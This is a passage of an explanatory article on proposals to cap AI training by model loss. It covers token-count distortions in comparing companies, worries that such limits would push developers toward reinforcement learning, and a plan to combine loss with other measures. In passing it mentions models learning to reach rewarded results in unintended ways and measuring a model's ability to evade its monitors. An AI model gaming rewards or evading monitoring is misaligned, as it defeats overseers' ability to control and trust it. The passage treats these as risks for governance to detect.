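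Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a naive limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would correct for this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. But the companies would also have to use the same test text, and they don't want to share their best private code.

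Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Rewarding a model for results can also teach it to get them in ways its developers never intended. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman added that companies under such a limit would keep discovering better algorithms and could make a sudden leap if the limit ended. He prefers caps on computing power. Davidmanheim agreed that limiting pretraining alone would not be enough, but thought loss was harder to game than most alternatives.

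These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposed limits would also use other measurements. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and he offered to share data with OpenAI and others. If each measure had its own limit, a model that had learned to evade its monitors could trigger a halt even if its loss and overall score had barely changed.
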